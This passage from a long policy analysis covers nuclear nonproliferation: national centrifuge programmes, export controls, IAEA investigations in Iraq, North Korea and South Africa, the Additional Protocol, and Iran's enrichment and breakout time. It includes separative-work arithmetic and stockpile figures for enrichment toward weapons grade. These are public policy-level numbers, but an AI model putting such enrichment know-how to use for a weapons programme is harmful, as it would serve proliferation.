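- The United States and Britain each started a programme in 1960 with no more than 15 technical staff, who had essentially no relevant experience and only basic metalworking equipment. Both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months.
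- Australia started with three people and never had more than six. It took almost six years, the slowest independent programme on record, though this figure runs to a working cascade, which is a later stage.
- Across all the programmes with known dates, the average time to a design ready for mass production was 25 months.

Most of these programmes date from the 1960s and 1970s, before engineers had desktop computers, modern machine tools or a large published literature. Kemp expects building centrifuges in quantity to take more people but less skill. Whether a state builds them therefore depends on its motives and its ability to organise the work, and governments should concentrate on the motives. Kemp suggests security guarantees for threatened states and cuts in existing arsenals, so that nuclear weapons lose some of their prestige.

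The list of 20 offers some support for this. Ten of the countries on it never built a nuclear weapon. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden all had working centrifuges, so a lack of technology cannot fully explain why they didn't build one. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most such countries seem content with being able to build a weapon if they ever need one.

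The list is weaker evidence about what "nearly all" states could do. It includes Libya, whose programme never succeeded, according to a footnote in the same chapter. Most of the countries that managed alone were rich and industrial. China, India and Brazil are the main exceptions, and each had a much larger scientific establishment than most developing countries. American studies from around 1960, since published by the National Security Archive, estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from an industrial country, and would struggle to keep the plant completely secret. Technology has improved a great deal since then, but eight years is much longer than 25 months.

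The countries that caused the most alarm also went abroad for help. According to the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign procurement. Kemp replies that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya had started their own programmes before they turned to the black market, and that only Iraq and South Africa received help good enough to speed them up. But starting a programme is not evidence that it would have succeeded, and governments with other options don't usually pay millions for stolen designs. MIT News reported on public evidence, gathered by Kemp and the consultant Joshua Pollack, that North Korea may have learned to build centrifuges and related equipment at home, which would bring it closer to Kemp's account.

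Kemp is probably right that a few competent engineers in most countries can develop a simple centrifuge. It is less clear that most governments could then run thousands of them together as a plant.

### Bad management and the value of delay

Nuclear weapons programmes often fail or run late even where the technology is available. *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) finds that at least half of the projects launched since 1970 definitively failed, and that even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. Hymans blames management. A Carnegie Endowment review of the book (2013) contrasts Yugoslavia, where poor organisation and the emigration of scientists undermined the programme, with China, where Mao Zedong gave the programme high priority and a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to run it.

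War on the Rocks applies a similar explanation to Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein. Both weakened state institutions to keep power for themselves, which left few people able to plan a complicated project or tell the leader it was failing. Libya's scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results.

This argument counts against export controls as well as against Kemp. If bad management stopped Libya, export controls deserve less credit. Kemp accepts that running a research programme is still the hard part, but thinks this difficulty will stop only a small share of future attempts. He also concedes that technical barriers can make a badly run programme worse, which may be the best case for export controls. A well-run programme can find a substitute for a part it cannot buy, but a badly run one may lose years or turn to a smuggler, as Libya did when it ordered 10,000 centrifuges.

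Export controls have at most delayed competent governments. Western governments detected the programmes in Pakistan and Iran early enough to obstruct their purchases, and Kemp accepts that this slowed both programmes but reversed neither. The value of the delay depends on what other governments do with it. In Libya, two decades of failure left time for sanctions and negotiation to work. Pakistan took about eight years to get from its first purchases to a small but steady supply of HEU, and nobody persuaded it to stop in that time.

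LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely favourable reply to Kemp, treats the argument as a case for rebalancing policy towards states' motives and calculations. That is easier to defend than abandoning supply controls, because export controls can provide some of the time diplomats need to change a government's motives.

### Resolution 1540, catch-all controls and interdiction

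Khan's network had exploited a gap in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, which apply only to its members. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to adopt export controls on technology for weapons of mass destruction and to make private trafficking in it a crime. Pakistan had confirmed that year that Khan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Hibbs notes that it changed its policy and embraced nuclear trade controls.

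The resolution closed an obvious legal gap, but a law only helps if a country has officials who can enforce it. Wood and colleagues judged in 2008 that the resolution was important but neither perfect nor easy to carry out, especially in poor countries. Some of Khan's associates were still at large, and qualified engineers were available for hire. The number of sales the resolution has prevented is hard to estimate because smugglers who give up leave no record.

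Catch-all controls, which the NSG also adopted in 2004, could in principle cover the ordinary goods that go into a simple centrifuge, but only if somebody has already discovered the weapons programme. Kemp adds that front companies can hide the real customer, that makers of ordinary goods may not realise they need a licence, and that some countries have no such controls. Governments also have to agree that the buyer wants a weapon, which is difficult when the buyer says it is making reactor fuel.

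The *BBC China* seizure is the best evidence for interdiction. The Wilson Center credits it to the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to stop such shipments. The seizure exposed much of the network and led investigators to the equipment in South Africa. But it depended on intelligence from inside one factory, and the authorities still missed the components that arrived the following March.

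All three measures work best against states that buy abroad. Kemp warns that the more successful the measures are, the more likely future programmes are to make their own equipment from the start, leaving no foreign orders for intelligence agencies to trace.

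## Iraq, North Korea and South Africa: finding material that was not declared

During the 1980s Iraq built equipment for enriching uranium largely in its own workshops, as Kemp expects future weapons programmes to do. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre in those years and found the declared material in order. The agency learned about the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. Soon afterwards it had to check what North Korea and South Africa had produced before its inspectors arrived, and it did much better than it had in Iraq. In all three countries inspectors had to look for what the government might have left out of its declaration, whereas in Japan they measured what the operator showed them.

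### Iraq: four locations at Tuwaitha

The research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, had hundreds of buildings, but inspectors could enter only four locations: two reactors, a store of fresh fuel and a small pilot plant for making fuel. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with current and former IAEA officials recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, Richard Hooper recalls that every part of Iraq's weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. An earth bank more than 30 metres high, which Iraq built after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, hid most of the site from visitors. Inspectors came each April and November, and Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's Iraq team, says that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits.

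Baute blames the rules, and the governments that wrote them, more than the agency. Those governments assumed that a country that had signed the Nonproliferation Treaty would keep to it, so inspectors checked only declared material. This is mostly fair, but published sources in the late 1980s showed that Iraq was interested in centrifuges, and some intelligence services knew more. The agency's Board held that the agency should not use information that only some states could provide. Baute thinks the clues could have revealed that something was wrong, but not how much, because inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites.

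The ceasefire terms, in Security Council Resolution 687, let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq without notice, see any document and interview anyone. Baute calls these "dream conditions" and doubts that any country would accept them unless forced to.

Iraq's first declaration was a single page denying that it had a nuclear programme, although it had run a declared one for years. The first inspectors arrived in May 1991 and photographed a large plant at Tarmiya that used a lot of electricity. They came back thinking it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose. In Vienna, a Manhattan Project veteran told them that the photographs showed two halls, one for enriching uranium to about 5% and a smaller one for enriching it further, the same arrangement as at Oak Ridge. Iraq was building calutrons, the magnetic enrichment machines that Libya had failed to buy from France.

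On the next inspection, a team chased a covered truck and photographed a huge round magnet on it while Iraqi soldiers fired shots. In July, Iraq admitted what Tarmiya was for. The army had already hauled much of the equipment into the desert, blown it up and buried it. The inspectors dug it up. Later that year, a source inside Iraq revealed where officials were temporarily keeping some of the programme's papers. The inspectors reached them in time, then sat in a car park and refused to leave without them. One of the papers proved that Iraq had been developing a weapon, which it had always denied.

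Iraq had not made enough HEU for a bomb, but it had worked on two methods of enrichment, and outsiders had noticed only the centrifuges. Centrifuges need advanced materials and machines, which Iraq had to buy abroad, and its purchases left evidence across Europe. The other method used calutrons, which Iraq built almost entirely at home, and hardly anyone outside the programme knew about them. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had feared that inspectors would miss a factory working on a principle they had never heard of, but calutrons used a principle from 1943 that few people were still looking for.

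Even with unlimited access, the inspectors needed years to understand what they had found. Iraq took about two years to produce the engineer who could explain its centrifuge design, which he did in five minutes. Hooper thinks early access to the right people would have cut four years of work on the centrifuges to about four months. The inspectors also made little progress in understanding Iraq's weapon development until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. By 1997 the one-page declaration had grown to several thousand pages. The agency told the Security Council that it had a "coherent picture" of the programme, which was less than the "full, final and complete" account the Council had asked for.

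### North Korea: plutonium with the wrong age

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon since 1986 and, around 1987, had begun building a large reprocessing plant that it called a Radiochemical Laboratory. In its initial report of 4 May 1992, it declared that it had reprocessed fuel there once, in 1990. According to a UN account, it showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from damaged fuel rods and was all it had ever separated.

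The inspectors asked to wipe surfaces in the plant with pieces of cloth, called swipes, to collect dust for analysis. North Korea agreed, although it had no obligation to. Laura Rockwood, then an IAEA lawyer, says in the PNNL interviews that the North Koreans did not know how powerful the technique was. The agency had only just begun using it, in Iraq.

Plutonium carries a clock. A small part of it is the isotope Pu-241, half of which decays into another element, americium-241, in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes americium along with the other impurities, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. Americium then builds up at a known rate. If *t* is the number of years since separation, the ratio of the two is very nearly:

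**Am-241 ÷ Pu-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1**

This gives a ratio of about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. Plutonium that North Korea had separated in 1990 should have had a ratio of about 0.10 in 1992. The particles on the swipes instead appeared to come from three separations at different times.

The laboratories could see this only because they analysed individual particles. In a bulk sample, an equal mixture of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium would also have shown a ratio of about 0.10, consistent with North Korea's account. The method also assumes that the plant removed practically all the americium each time. Any left behind would make the plutonium look older than it is.

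North Korea's finished plutonium also had a different mixture of isotopes from the plutonium in its liquid waste. The two should match if they come from a single reprocessing campaign. Each batch of fuel has its own mixture because the share of Pu-240 in its plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared the product and the waste to two gloves that don't fit. The swipes also picked up plutonium whose composition matched nothing North Korea had declared.

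Together, these findings were strong evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They did not show how much it had separated. Dating can distinguish separate campaigns, but a few particles look the same whether they come from a gram or a kilogram. According to the UN account, the undeclared plutonium could have amounted to either, and only a more probing investigation could determine which.

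The best remaining evidence was the waste, which shows how much fuel went through the plant. Satellite photographs showed a Soviet-designed site that resembled a waste store, also Soviet-designed, that inspectors had seen in Iraq. Later photographs showed that North Korea had covered the site with earth and planted trees there. In early 1993 the agency showed these pictures to its Board and asked for a special inspection, which it had never done before in a case like this. Hooper thinks the pictures mattered more than the request, because the Board accepted from then on that the agency could use intelligence from member states in ordinary safeguards work. North Korea refused the inspection and in March announced that it would leave the treaty.

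### South Africa: fifteen years of operating records

After building and giving up six nuclear weapons, South Africa needed other countries to believe it had no HEU left over. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa's president ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990. By 6 September 1991, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect, technicians had melted down all the HEU from the weapons and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had made it. South Africa then declared the HEU to the IAEA without mentioning the weapons. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the declaration was complete.

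The inspectors could weigh and analyse the HEU that South Africa presented, but to find out whether any was missing, they had to work out how much the country could have made. Its Pilot Enrichment Plant had produced HEU from January 1978 to November 1989, except for almost two years when technical problems stopped production.

They first tried a balance of U-235, in which the amount entering the plant in natural uranium should equal the amount leaving in enriched and depleted uranium. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an "apparent discrepancy". Staff had measured the enriched product carefully but had no proper measurement programme for depleted uranium, which the plant's managers thought had little value.

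A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why this mattered so much. Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium to 90% and leaves 0.45% U-235 in the depleted uranium. Each kilogram of product then requires about 343 kg of natural uranium. The product contains 0.9 kg of U-235, but the 342 kg of depleted uranium contains about 1.5 kg. If the plant made 400 kg of HEU, a 5% error in measuring the depleted uranium would amount to about 31 kg of U-235, more than one significant quantity (SQ).

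Hooper therefore estimated the plant's production from its operating history. South Africa had kept 15 years of records, although its safeguards agreement would have required only five. The records showed which parts of the plant ran and when, the operating conditions, the uranium that went in and came out, and, from 1980, electricity use. The agency's team went through thousands of records with hand calculators and subtracted losses, including uranium that reacted chemically inside the plant. Engineers who had worked there explained the problems. Hooper did not know the declared figure until he had finished his estimate, which makes the agreement between the two figures more convincing.

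Forged records could have defeated this method. The agency had the FBI and laboratories in other countries date samples of the ink and paper, and their results matched the dates on the pages. Hooper had already trusted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the writers' idiosyncrasies.

In September 1993 the agency judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made about as much HEU as South Africa had declared. Re-examining the records had also substantially reduced the discrepancy in the U-235 balance. The reports do not give the size of the discrepancy, so outsiders cannot tell how many SQ the remaining uncertainty might cover. The balance at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, still showed a discrepancy. No one had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme.

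President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's weapons programme in March 1993. The agency's September 1992 report had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, and it seems to have been right, but it did not mention a weapons programme, past or present. Inspectors had even visited an air force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had drilled two test shafts in the 1970s but never used them. They saw a metal shed with a concrete floor and found no sign of nuclear testing. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspections, says in the PNNL interviews that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself if de Klerk had not disclosed the programme, because South Africa had far more HEU than its research reactor needed. He may be right, but no such suspicion appears in the 1992 report.

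The Nautilus Institute's *Verification of DPRK Nuclear Disarmament* describes South Africa as the only country that has produced nuclear weapons and then disarmed completely. Inspectors there had, and depended on, access to any place and any person they asked for. Kelley (2023), who took part in weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, cautions in a report for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI that success in South Africa does not guarantee success in the next country. Inspectors could have found it much harder to clear an equally honest government that had burned its operating records after five years.

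### What each method can find

All three investigations combined several methods, and each method is good at finding some kinds of plant and poor at finding others.

| Method | Finds well | Finds badly |
|---|---|---|
| Swipe samples | Past or present enrichment and reprocessing in buildings that inspectors can enter | Any plant they don't know about |
| Krypton-85 in the air | Reprocessing while it is going on | Small or distant reprocessing plants, and all enrichment |
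| Satellite images | Reactors, reprocessing plants, waste sites and enrichment plants that use a lot of power | Centrifuge plants in ordinary buildings |
| Procurement data | Programmes that buy abroad, especially for centrifuges | Programmes that make their own equipment |
| Intelligence from people | Anything a well-placed source knows | Programmes with few participants and no defectors |

Swipes work because handling uranium or plutonium spreads particles too small to see, and it is very hard to remove them all. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle. A plant that has only ever made reactor fuel does not produce particles of 90% U-235, but one might have arrived on someone's clothes or on second-hand equipment. That possibility later complicated the investigation of Iran. Samples can also pick up contamination on the way to the laboratory. This happened to the agency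 early on and led it to build a clean laboratory.

Hooper considers this kind of sampling the most important technical measure ever introduced into safeguards. Before the Board accepted it for routine use, about a dozen countries let the agency test it in and around their nuclear plants. Any member of the Board could read the full results in Hooper's office, but only the representatives of Iran and Israel did.

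Krypton-85 is a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and stays there until a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel. It does not react with other substances, so it is hard to trap, and much of it usually escapes through the plant's chimney. Its half-life is almost 11 years, so it lasts long enough for instruments downwind to detect it without anyone entering the country. But the wind dilutes it, and large civil reprocessing plants have already added a good deal of it to the atmosphere. Instruments may not be able to distinguish the gas from a small, distant plant from that background. Enrichment plants do not dissolve spent fuel, so they do not release enough krypton-85 to reveal them.

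Satellites are more useful for monitoring a known site than for finding an unknown one. Since about 1999, the IAEA has been able to buy images that show details a metre across. These can reveal a new building or a recently buried waste site, but they show much less about what happens indoors. During the Gulf War, Iraq moved its spent reactor fuel to pools on a farm near Tuwaitha, and Perricos says the satellites missed it completely.

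Procurement data became more useful once the IAEA collected it systematically. In Iraq, inspectors wrote down the serial numbers of important machines and asked the manufacturers what else they had sold. If a company had sold five machines and the inspectors had found one, they asked Iraq for the other four. They also traced a machine for making centrifuge rotors to a warehouse a few kilometres from the IAEA's offices in Vienna. Sanctions had stopped it on its way to Iraq, and its resin matched the resin in rotors the inspectors had already seized.

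Intelligence led inspectors to the papers in the car park, but also to many places that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, governments gave the agency documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Several national intelligence services had already handled the documents, but Baute saw within a couple of hours that they were wrong. His team found no sign that Iraq had revived its programme, and the American-led survey after the war confirmed this. The inspectors could judge new claims because they already knew Iraq's programme so well. They would not have that knowledge of a country where they had only counted declared material.

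Plutonium production is fairly easy to detect because it requires a reactor, which gives off heat, and a reprocessing plant, which gives off krypton. A small centrifuge plant is harder to detect. If its builders make their own parts, inspectors may have to rely on a human source to learn which building to take swipe samples from.

### Correct and complete: the Additional Protocol

After these cases, the IAEA began to distinguish correct declarations from complete ones. A declaration is correct if the material in it exists as described, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Iraq's declarations in the 1980s may well have been correct about the four locations at Tuwaitha, but they were badly incomplete. In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson describe how safeguards, which had mostly been numerical checks on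 a state's accounts, came to include looking for signs of undeclared work.

Some governments told Blix that the agency already had the powers it needed, because it could demand special inspections. Hooper, who managed the reform, disagreed. He thought the difficulty was always information, since inspectors with the right to visit any suspicious building still have to know that it exists. The agency therefore divided its proposals in two. In 1995 it went ahead with measures it considered legal under existing agreements, such as taking swipe samples wherever inspectors already had access. The rest needed new legal authority, and the Board approved them in 1997 as the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept.

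A state with a protocol has to declare much more than nuclear material:

- uranium mines, and research on enrichment or reprocessing even if it uses no nuclear material
- every building on a nuclear site, and what it is for
- factories that make centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment, and exports of such equipment

Inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site to check that nothing is missing from the declaration, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. If the state cannot give them access, it can offer a nearby location instead. Measuring krypton and other traces across a whole region is possible in principle, but only after the Board has approved the procedures.

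These powers would probably have made a large difference at Tuwaitha, where Iraq would have had to list and open hundreds of buildings. They would have helped less at Tarmiya, which Iraq could have left off its list. The agency would then have needed some other reason to look there, such as a satellite photograph or a tip. Baute objects when newspapers describe the protocol as "anytime, anywhere" access, which is closer to what inspectors had in Iraq after the war.

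The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The EU (2026) told the agency's Board in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had joined that year, which would make 146. The countries that had stayed out in the early 2020s included Argentina and Brazil, which are important because both can enrich uranium.

If a state has both agreements and the agency finds nothing suspicious, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. It calls this the broader conclusion. For other states with comprehensive agreements, the agency can vouch at most for the declared material. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63. It could not do so for Ukraine, where the war keeps inspectors from some of the declared material, although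 it saw no sign of a weapons programme there.

The agency infers the broader conclusion from not finding anything. Bytchkov and Carlson explain that all the agency's methods assume that a state that breaks its agreement will leave signs inspectors should be able to detect. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor or a reprocessing plant but much weaker for a centrifuge plant that a country has built by itself, so the broader conclusion is better evidence about plutonium than about HEU. It is also stronger evidence in an open country, where an engineer or a journalist might talk.

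### North Korea after 1993

When North Korea refused the special inspection, the IAEA had no further powers of its own to use, so it reported to the UN Security Council that it could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the Council can impose sanctions on a state that violates its safeguards agreement, but in May 1993 it only called on North Korea to comply. China was reluctant to support anything stronger. An attack on Yongbyon would have been very dangerous, because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery.

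North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June, and in October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It froze its existing reactor, fuel plant and reprocessing plant, and stopped building two larger reactors, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. It prevented a great deal of plutonium production, since the UN account estimates that the smaller of the two unfinished reactors, due in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kg a year. Without the swipe samples, there might have been no freeze. But the agreement postponed the inspection of the waste, and the agency never found out how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

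The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and resumed separating plutonium. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, fourteen years after the samples had contradicted its declaration. Iraq lost its programme because it was defeated in a war, and South Africa chose to give up its weapons. North Korea had neither been defeated nor decided to disarm, and better laboratory work could not have made it give up its programme.

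The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's priorities. Rockwood told NK News that North Korea is unlikely to invite inspectors back except as part of a wider deal, because it remembers what they found last time.

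## Iran, 2002 to 2026: enrichment limits, warning time and lost verification

Inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium for about twenty years, whereas they never got to measure the plutonium at issue in the dispute with North Korea. Governments negotiated over how far Iran could enrich its uranium, how much it could keep and how fast it could make more.

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme began in August 2002, when an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, based largely on technology from Khan's network. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and sent the matter to the UN Security Council the following February, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. The Council passed six resolutions on the programme between 2006 and 2010 and told Iran to stop enriching, but Iran continued. Iran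 says the programme is entirely peaceful, and the Nonproliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb, so the argument came to depend on how much more enrichment Iran's uranium would need before it could be used in a bomb.

### Measuring the work of enrichment

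Separative work is a single measure of enrichment that increases with both the amount of uranium a plant enriches and how far it enriches it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant to a pump, which can lift a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further.

Separative work units (SWU) measure the work of enriching uranium. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute, so 100 of them running for six months do about 50. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, estimates that turning natural uranium into one significant quantity (SQ) of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

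The work of enriching natural uranium to 90% U-235 is spread very unevenly across enrichment levels. The table applies the standard formula to a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% U-235 in its waste.

| Enrichment | Separative work per kg of U-235 in the product | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 144 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 192 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 209 SWU | 97% |
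| 90% | 214 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium for an ordinary power station takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. At 20% enrichment, about a ninth of that work remains, and at 60% hardly any.

Published figures for Iran also show that very little work remains once uranium reaches 60%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that Iran's stock of 60% uranium took about 55,330 SWU to make, and that enriching it to 90% would take another 564 SWU, or about 1% more. The table implies a little under 3%. The exact figure depends on how much U-235 the operator is willing to leave behind.

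### Is 20% the right line?

The IAEA draws the line between civil and weapon-usable uranium at 20% enrichment. According to the Belfer Center's *The Iran War*, this is about the concentration at which a nuclear explosive becomes theoretically possible, though hardly practical. Below the line, the IAEA's significant quantity is three times as large, and its detection goal is a year instead of a month.

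Separative work does not jump at 20%, so uranium enriched to 19.9% has taken practically the same amount as uranium enriched to 20.1%. This hardly mattered for power reactors while nearly all of them used fuel below 5%, but many of the small reactors now under development would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10% and 20% U-235.

In June 2024 Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* that a bomb-maker could use HALEU without enriching it further. *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works, says this poses a greater risk of terrorism and proliferation than the American government and industry had admitted. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, rejected these concerns in an open letter that September, and the five replied in November.

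Both sides asked the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, to assess the risk. In January 2025 its head said it was finalising plans for a National Academies study, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). She said the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the form, quantity and enrichment of its fuel.

Lyman (2025) returned to the subject that November in *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, with a declassified document almost fifty years old that helps explain how the IAEA's rules came about. The document contains an American regulator's comments on a State Department cable about safeguards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), in *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel*, describes it as evidence that reactors using this fuel urgently need an international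 review. Moore quotes Lyman's observation that the IAEA still bases its inspection goals on the values in its first glossary, from 1980.

Outsiders probably can't settle whether HALEU is directly usable in a weapon, but Lyman's case for a review doesn't depend on that. By the figures in the table, a country with HALEU just under 20% would need about a third as much enrichment work to reach 90% as a country with ordinary reactor fuel, so if it had an enrichment plant, it could get there in about a third of the time. Yet the IAEA's goal for both fuels is to detect a diversion within a year. The 20% line is still useful because inspectors can measure it and governments have agreed on it, but it is a poor guide to how much warning they would get.

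### A year's warning: the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran could continue to enrich uranium, but under limits that gave it a long breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. As a first approximation:

**Breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work the plant can do in a year**

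The agreement limited both parts of this sum.

| What the agreement limited | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% U-235 | About two-fifths of the work for 90% remained undone, even for the uranium Iran had already enriched |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67%, or the equivalent | The stock held about 7 kg of U-235, less than a third of an SQ |
| Centrifuges in use for enrichment | 5,060 IR-1 machines | They could do about 5,000 SWU a year |

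The permitted stock of enriched uranium was too small for a weapon, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Producing one significant quantity (SQ) that way takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU), and the centrifuges Iran could run under the agreement supplied about 5,000 SWU a year, so it would have taken about a year. Using the permitted stock would have saved roughly two months, but breakdowns and rearranging the machines would have added some time. Before the agreement, Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, according to Heinonen. They could have done the same work in under seven months, and sooner with the uranium Iran had already enriched.

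The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) confirms that the limits would have kept breakout time at a minimum of one year for at least ten years. The one-year figure was the negotiators' target and does not appear in the agreement, which instead sets limits that inspectors could check. A year is also a reasonable time for diplomacy, because it would have given the IAEA time to report a violation and governments time to argue about it, impose sanctions and see whether they worked.

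The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's ability to make weapons, and that the estimate assumes Iran would use its declared plants. Iran would still have to build the weapon after it had the uranium. NTI reports that many experts found the breakout scenario artificial, since a government would be unlikely to start a crisis by racing to a single bomb at an inspected plant. Some worried more about secret plants.

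These objections are mostly right, but a government that wants a bomb still needs a source of uranium. A long breakout time at the declared plants forces it either to risk early discovery there or to build an entire secret programme. The agreement also made a secret programme harder, because while it was working, Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol and inspectors could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

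### From a year to a week

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped the additional monitoring. Two months later it began stockpiling uranium enriched to 60%, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

Breakout time fell from a year to "as little as one week" by March 2022, according to a State Department official cited by the Congressional Research Service. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

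Iran had greatly improved both its centrifuges and its stockpile of enriched uranium. Its newer IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges each do an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year, several times as much as an IR-1. The change in the stockpile mattered even more. The 5,060 IR-1s that the 2015 agreement allowed could enrich all the 60% uranium to weapons grade, which takes 564 SWU, in about six weeks, producing enough for several weapons. Once a country has a large stock at 60%, limits on its centrifuges no longer give much warning.

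Some of the loss was permanent. American officials thought that returning to all the limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time again, but to less than a year. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges, but its engineers would still have known how to run the more advanced models. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that Iran's progress could soon make the one-year breakout time difficult or impossible to restore.

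Critics blame the agreement's design as well as its collapse. *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a Washington institute that opposed the agreement, argues that it would eventually have permitted a massive expansion of enrichment. The limits on enrichment capacity and the stockpile were due to begin expiring in January 2026, so breakout time would have started to shrink then even if everyone had complied. But Iran's breakout time had already fallen to about a week by early 2022, almost four years earlier. The withdrawal therefore brought the danger forward, although the agreement would have needed a successor anyway.

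A breakout time of a week was also shorter than the usual month between IAEA visits, so Iran could in principle have produced weapons-grade uranium between two of them. Frequent inspections could still have detected this, but mostly after the uranium had been produced.

### The stockpile on 13 June 2025

The last good figures for Iran's uranium are for the day Israel began bombing its nuclear plants. The IAEA put the total at 9,874.9 kg. All but 834.4 kg of this was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes into centrifuges. The U-235 figures below are upper limits, because the agency reports each batch as enriched "up to" a given level.

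| Enrichment | Uranium | U-235, at most | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 or 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The 60% uranium contained about 265 kg of U-235 (440.9 kg × 0.6), or 10.6 SQ at 25 kg per SQ. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The 60% uranium made up about 5% of the hexafluoride by weight but accounted for roughly half of the separative work in Iran's stockpile.

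In the row for 20%, the 37 kg of U-235 amounts to half an SQ if the uranium is just below 20% and one and a half SQs if it is at 20%, because the IAEA draws its line there. Iran had a civil use for uranium at this level in the Tehran Research Reactor, which runs on it and makes medical isotopes, among other things. The civil case for 60% is much weaker. Iran is the only member of the treaty without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium at that level.

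The agency was also unusually sure of the amount. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% stock and estimated the remaining 8 kg, which held less than 5 kg of U-235. Iran stored its enriched uranium in containers that inspectors could weigh, sample and seal, whereas at Rokkasho measurement error alone could hide many SQ.

### The strikes and the end of inspections

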